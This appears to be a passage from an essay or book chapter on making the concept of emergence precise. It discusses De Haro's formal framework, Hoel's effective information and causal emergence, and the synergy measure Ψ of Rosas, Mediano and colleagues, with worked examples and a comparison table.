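Butterfield can leave emergence informal because a few clear examples are enough to refute an implication. An informal concept is less useful to a biologist who wants to know whether anything in recordings from hundreds of neurons is emergent. Rizi thinks that emergent behaviour can have objective, measurable signatures, such as the strength of causal relations. Several researchers have tried to replace the informal concept with an exact definition or a quantity in bits.

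### A mismatch between two maps

In *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences* (2019), the philosopher Sebastian De Haro defines emergence formally but doesn't give it a number. De Haro separates a theory's mathematics from what it describes. A "bare" theory consists of states, quantities and rules for how they change, with no physical meaning. An interpretation maps the bare theory to things in the actual world or a possible one. The definition also requires a linkage map from the bare bottom theory T_b to the bare top theory T_t. The linkage map may take a limit, drop small terms or compare different solutions, and it must send several items in T_b to the same item in T_t.

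We can then get from T_b to the world either by interpreting T_b directly or by first moving to T_t and interpreting that. If both routes lead to the same things, only the description can be new, and De Haro calls this epistemic emergence. If the route through T_t leads to something the direct route doesn't reach, the emergence is ontological.

One of De Haro's examples is a particle without mass. In relativity, the same equations of motion cover particles of any mass m, including zero. We take T_b to be the equations for masses above zero, T_t to be the equations for m = 0, and the linkage map to be the limit as m shrinks to zero. A particle with energy E has the speed

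v = c √(1 − (mc²/E)²),

where c is the speed of light, so in the limit every particle moves at speed c.

Suppose we send off two particles of equal mass in the same direction, the faster one t₀ seconds after the slower. If their speeds are v₂ and v₁, the second catches up with the first at time

t = v₂t₀ / (v₂ − v₁)

after the first one left. Let the delay be one second and let the second particle have twice the energy of the first. If mc² is a tenth of the first particle's energy, they meet after 4.4 minutes. If it is a hundredth, they meet after 7.4 hours, and if it is a thousandth, after a month. Without mass they never meet, because both move at the speed of light.

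A particle with mass also has a rest frame, a point of view from which it stands still, and a massless one has none. De Haro argues that if we interpret T_b first and then set m to zero, we get a contradictory object, a particle that has a rest frame but moves at the speed of light. If we set m to zero first, we get an ordinary massless particle, such as a photon. The result depends on the order of the two steps, so masslessness is emergent.

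We can deduce the massless equations from the general ones by setting m = 0. On De Haro's account, this is compatible with emergence because reduction relates the bare theories, while emergence concerns their interpretations. Not every linkage map is a reduction, however. De Haro denies that the map for spontaneous magnetisation is one, because its limit involves discontinuities.

The framework defines one kind of novelty exactly, but whether something counts as emergent depends heavily on how we interpret T_b. A physicist could take "a particle of mass m" to mean whatever obeys the equations for that value of m. With m = 0, both routes lead to the photon and nothing emerges. De Haro's rule is to choose the best interpretation before asking about emergence and then keep it. This prevents cheating, but it doesn't help us choose between two interpretations that fit the evidence equally well.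 The same difficulty arises with water. De Haro considers liquid water emergent if the molecular theory, as we interpret it, describes only collections of molecules and no continuous liquid. Someone who thinks a liquid just is a large collection of molecules will interpret the theory differently.

Any difference between the two destinations, however small, is enough for emergence. De Haro doesn't require robustness either, although the example has some, since the massless particle is new compared with particles of every mass above zero, not just one.

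### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who developed the idea with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013, measures how strongly a system's present state determines its next one. We put the system into each of its states equally often and see where it goes. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, calls the result effective information, or EI:

EI = H(next state) − H(next state | chosen state).

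H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If n outcomes are equally likely, H is log₂ n. The first term is our uncertainty about the next state if we don't know which state was chosen, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains if we do.

Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random, possibly the same one. From the eighth, it never moves. We can calculate EI as follows:

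1. We choose each state with probability 1/8. The system then lands in any given one of the first seven with probability 7 × 1/8 × 1/7 = 1/8, and in the eighth with probability 1/8. All eight are equally likely, so the first term is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
2. If we chose one of the first seven, seven outcomes are equally likely, and log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty remain. If we chose the eighth, none remains.
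3. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits.
4. EI is therefore 3 − 2.46 ≈ 0.54 bits. (Hoel gives 0.55.)

Now we group the first seven states into a macrostate A and call the eighth B. We choose A and B with probability 1/2 each, and the system always stays in the macrostate we chose. The first term is 1 bit and the second is zero, so EI is 1 bit. This is about 0.46 bits more than the EI of the original eight states, and Hoel calls the gain causal emergence. He compares it to sending messages over a noisy line, where two signals that are never confused can convey more information than eight that are often confused.

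EI doesn't capture novelty in this example. The macrostate A doesn't change over time, but neither does the eighth microstate, so this behaviour isn't new at the macro level. EI comes closer to capturing robustness, because A screens off its seven microstates, meaning that the next macrostate doesn't depend on which of them the system is in.

### Two different experiments

The gain of 0.46 bits comes entirely from a change in the interventions. At the microscopic level we chose the eighth state in one trial out of eight, and at the macroscopic level in one out of two. If we choose it in one trial out of eight at both levels, EI is 0.54 bits at both. If we choose it half the time and divide the other half equally among the other seven states, EI is 1 bit at both. In general, grouping states can't increase the information if the underlying probabilities stay the same.

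Hoel's 2016 paper explicitly attributes causal emergence to this change. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025) defends choosing the states equally often at each level by comparing it to testing a light switch, where we just compare "up" with "down" and don't weight the result by the number of atoms in the switch. This is a good reason to test macrostates equally often if we want to know what they do. But the two values of EI then come from different experiments, and the larger one isn't evidence that A and B have an influence that the eight microstates lack. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of these measures, adds the practical difficulty that observed data often leave out many of the states we are supposed to choose equally often.

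*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique from the California Institute of Technology, argues that Hoel's interventions on macrostates are also significantly ambiguous. Hoel gives all the microstates in a macrostate equal weight. If they have different effects, as a1 and a2 did in the earlier example of failed screening off, an experimenter whose equipment nearly always produces one of them will get a different result from Hoel's. The eight-state example avoids this problem because all seven microstates in A lead to A. The critique also finds that the result can depend on whether we leave out a variable before or after grouping the states.

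In *Causal emergence from effective information*, Dewhurst (2021) questions whether the measure is really causal or really about emergence, and argues that Hoel's reliance on interventions supports only an epistemic form of emergence. The eight-state example fits this conclusion, since one set of transition probabilities produces both values of EI. Hoel replies that prediction isn't causation. We could predict a thermostat's reading from the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in a room, but the temperature is necessary for that reading and those details aren't, because many other arrangements would produce it. This is much like Putnam's point about the peg and the square hole. Sober's answer that a cause described in too much detail can still be the cause applies here too.

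Another objection is that some deterministic systems cannot show causal emergence. If every microstate leads to exactly one next state, and no two lead to the same one, EI is already at its maximum and no grouping can raise it. The classical mechanics of an isolated gas has this one-to-one form, so such a gas would show no causal emergence, however novel its pressure. Hoel answers that uncertainty could disappear altogether only in a closed model of the entire universe, on which nobody could intervene from outside. Surroundings do disturb smaller systems, but then whether a gas shows causal emergence depends on whether we include its surroundings in the model.

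### The second version

Hoel's 2025 paper replaces EI with a score built from determinism, which is high if each state has a predictable effect, and specificity, which is high if different states have different effects. The score is their sum minus 1, which equals EI divided by log₂ n for a system with n states. For the eight-state example, it rises from 0.54/3 ≈ 0.18 to 1 when we group the first seven states.

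The new score can also indicate emergence when EI does not. Suppose a system has eight states in two blocks of four, and moves at random within whichever block it is in. EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two blocks, but the new score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the blocks.

Hoel says that causal emergence no longer depends on choosing states equally often. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, support this kind of claim by examining more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields and finding causal emergence across them. Hoel is right about the eight-state example, where the score still rises from 0.18 to 0.54 if we choose the eighth state one time in eight at both levels. But the information is 0.54 bits at both levels, and the score rises only because we divide by log₂ 2 = 1 instead of log₂ 8 = 3. The higher score shows that the two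 macrostates make better use of a smaller range of possibilities, but this isn't obviously additional causation. The agreement among the measures is also less impressive because Comolatti and Hoel attribute it to the measures having the same few ingredients.

Another complaint about the first version was that the result depended on the grouping. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) respond by examining every possible grouping (4,140 for eight states). They credit a grouping only with the amount by which its score exceeds the best score of any finer grouping it can be formed from. One of their systems has five states: a starting state, two that form a cycle and two at which the system can end. Only five of its 52 groupings receive any credit, and the natural division into start, cycle and end receives the most.

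This is a good answer for small systems because nobody has to pick the grouping by hand. But the method needs every transition probability, and the largest networks in the paper have 40 states, while a network of 40 neurons that can each be on or off has about a trillion states.

Other researchers have restricted which groupings are acceptable. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later variants of EI in which a macrostate must also predict the microstates to some chosen accuracy. A strict accuracy requirement would rule out Hoel's grouping of seven states, since someone who knows only that the system is in A has a one-in-seven chance of guessing its next microstate.

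### Information that no part has

In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues start by asking whether a property of the whole gives information about the future that the parts don't, rather than by grouping states. They use "causal" in the economist Clive Granger's sense, in which one thing causes another if it helps to predict it.

A system of two bits can change at random at each step while keeping its parity, meaning that an even number of 1s stays even and an odd number stays odd. From 00 it goes to 00 or 11, and from 01 to 01 or 10, with probability 1/2 each. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the present parity gives 1 bit of information about the next parity, because the parity never changes. Either bit alone gives no information about the next parity, because the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

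Information that we can get only from several parts together is called synergy. Information that each part gives separately is redundant if the parts share it and unique if only one of them has it. A quick test for synergy is the quantity Ψ, the information that a property of the whole gives about its own future minus the sum of what the single parts give about it. For the parity of the two bits,

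Ψ = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit.

A positive Ψ is enough for causal emergence on this account. The same system shows no causal emergence when measured by EI, because EI is 1 bit for the four pairs and also 1 bit for the two parities.

Ψ captures novelty in roughly Wimsatt's sense, because the whole gives more than the sum of its parts. But it doesn't guarantee robustness, because flipping either bit reverses the parity. This is why the evenness of a row was the earlier example of a property that supervenes without being emergent.

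The result also depends on what we count as a part. We can describe the same system by its first bit and its parity instead of its first and second bits. The states and transitions don't change, but parity is now one of the parts, so Ψ is 1 − (0 + 1) = 0. A physicist might object, perhaps rightly, that parity isn't a natural part, but that is a judgement about the comparison class, which we have to make separately from the formula.

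Hoel criticises measures of this type because they depend on how varied the observed states are. If the two bits always start with even parity, observing the parity gives no information, and Ψ drops to zero although the rule hasn't changed. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) combines the two approaches by choosing each state equally often, as Hoel does, and then dividing the information into components. This removes the dependence on the observed data but brings back the question of why the states should be equally likely.

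### Correcting for what the parts share

Ψ subtracts shared information once for every part that has it, and this flaw gets worse in large systems. Suppose a system has three parts, each with a private bit and a copy of one common bit. The common bit never changes, and the private bits are random except that their parity stays the same. The common bit and the parity, taken together as the property of the whole, give 2 bits about their own future. Each part gives 1 bit about that future, the common one, so Ψ is 2 − 3 = −1, even though no single part has the information in the parity.

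Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct this by adding back what Ψ subtracts too often. Here Ψ subtracts the common bit three times instead of once, so we add back 2 bits and get 1 bit. Further corrections deal with information that only some of the parts share. Sas and colleagues report that the new measures detect emergence in simulated flocks and in real flocking data.

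The correction requires a definition of how much information the parts share, and there are several. For the flocks, Sas and colleagues used the smallest amount of information that any single part gives. This is quick to compute and behaves much like other definitions when the variables follow normal distributions. But suppose two independent bits never change, and the property of the whole is the pair of them. Ψ is 2 − 2 = 0. Each bit gives 1 bit of information, so by this definition they share 1 bit, although they give information about different things. The corrected measure is then 1 bit, which would make the pair emergent even though the bits don't interact. With a definition that counts only information about the same thing, the corrected measure stays at zero. Sas and colleagues say the definitions usually give similar results in practice but need to be interpreted carefully.

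### What a number adds

The table compares the measures on three of these systems.

| System | Gain in EI | Gain in Hoel's 2025 score | Corrected Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states, with seven grouped | 0.46 bits | 0.82 | No value until we divide the system into parts |
| Two bits that keep their parity | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Two independent bits that never change | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 bit, depending on the definition of shared information |

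The measures disagree because they quantify different things. Hoel's measures capture how reliably states lead to distinct effects, while Ψ captures what we can't learn from the parts one at a time. Neither should be treated as the single correct measure of emergence, but a number is still useful for a fixed purpose. A computer can use it to search thousands of groupings that nobody would have thought of trying, and researchers have already applied Ψ to gene networks and recordings of human brains. Two people who get different values can also find out which assumption they disagree about.

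A number can also help us assess robustness if we recalculate it after changing the system. Hoel varies the eight-state example by giving the first seven states unequal probabilities of moving to one another. The microscopic EI rises to 0.81 bits, but the macroscopic EI stays at 1 bit because the system still never moves from those seven states to the eighth. If instead each of the seven had a one-in-ten chance of moving to the eighth, the macroscopic EI would drop to 0.76 bits. The macroscopic behaviour is therefore completely robust under the first change but only partly robust under the second. The calculation measures each effect, but we still have to decide which changes the behaviour should survive and how large a drop is acceptable.
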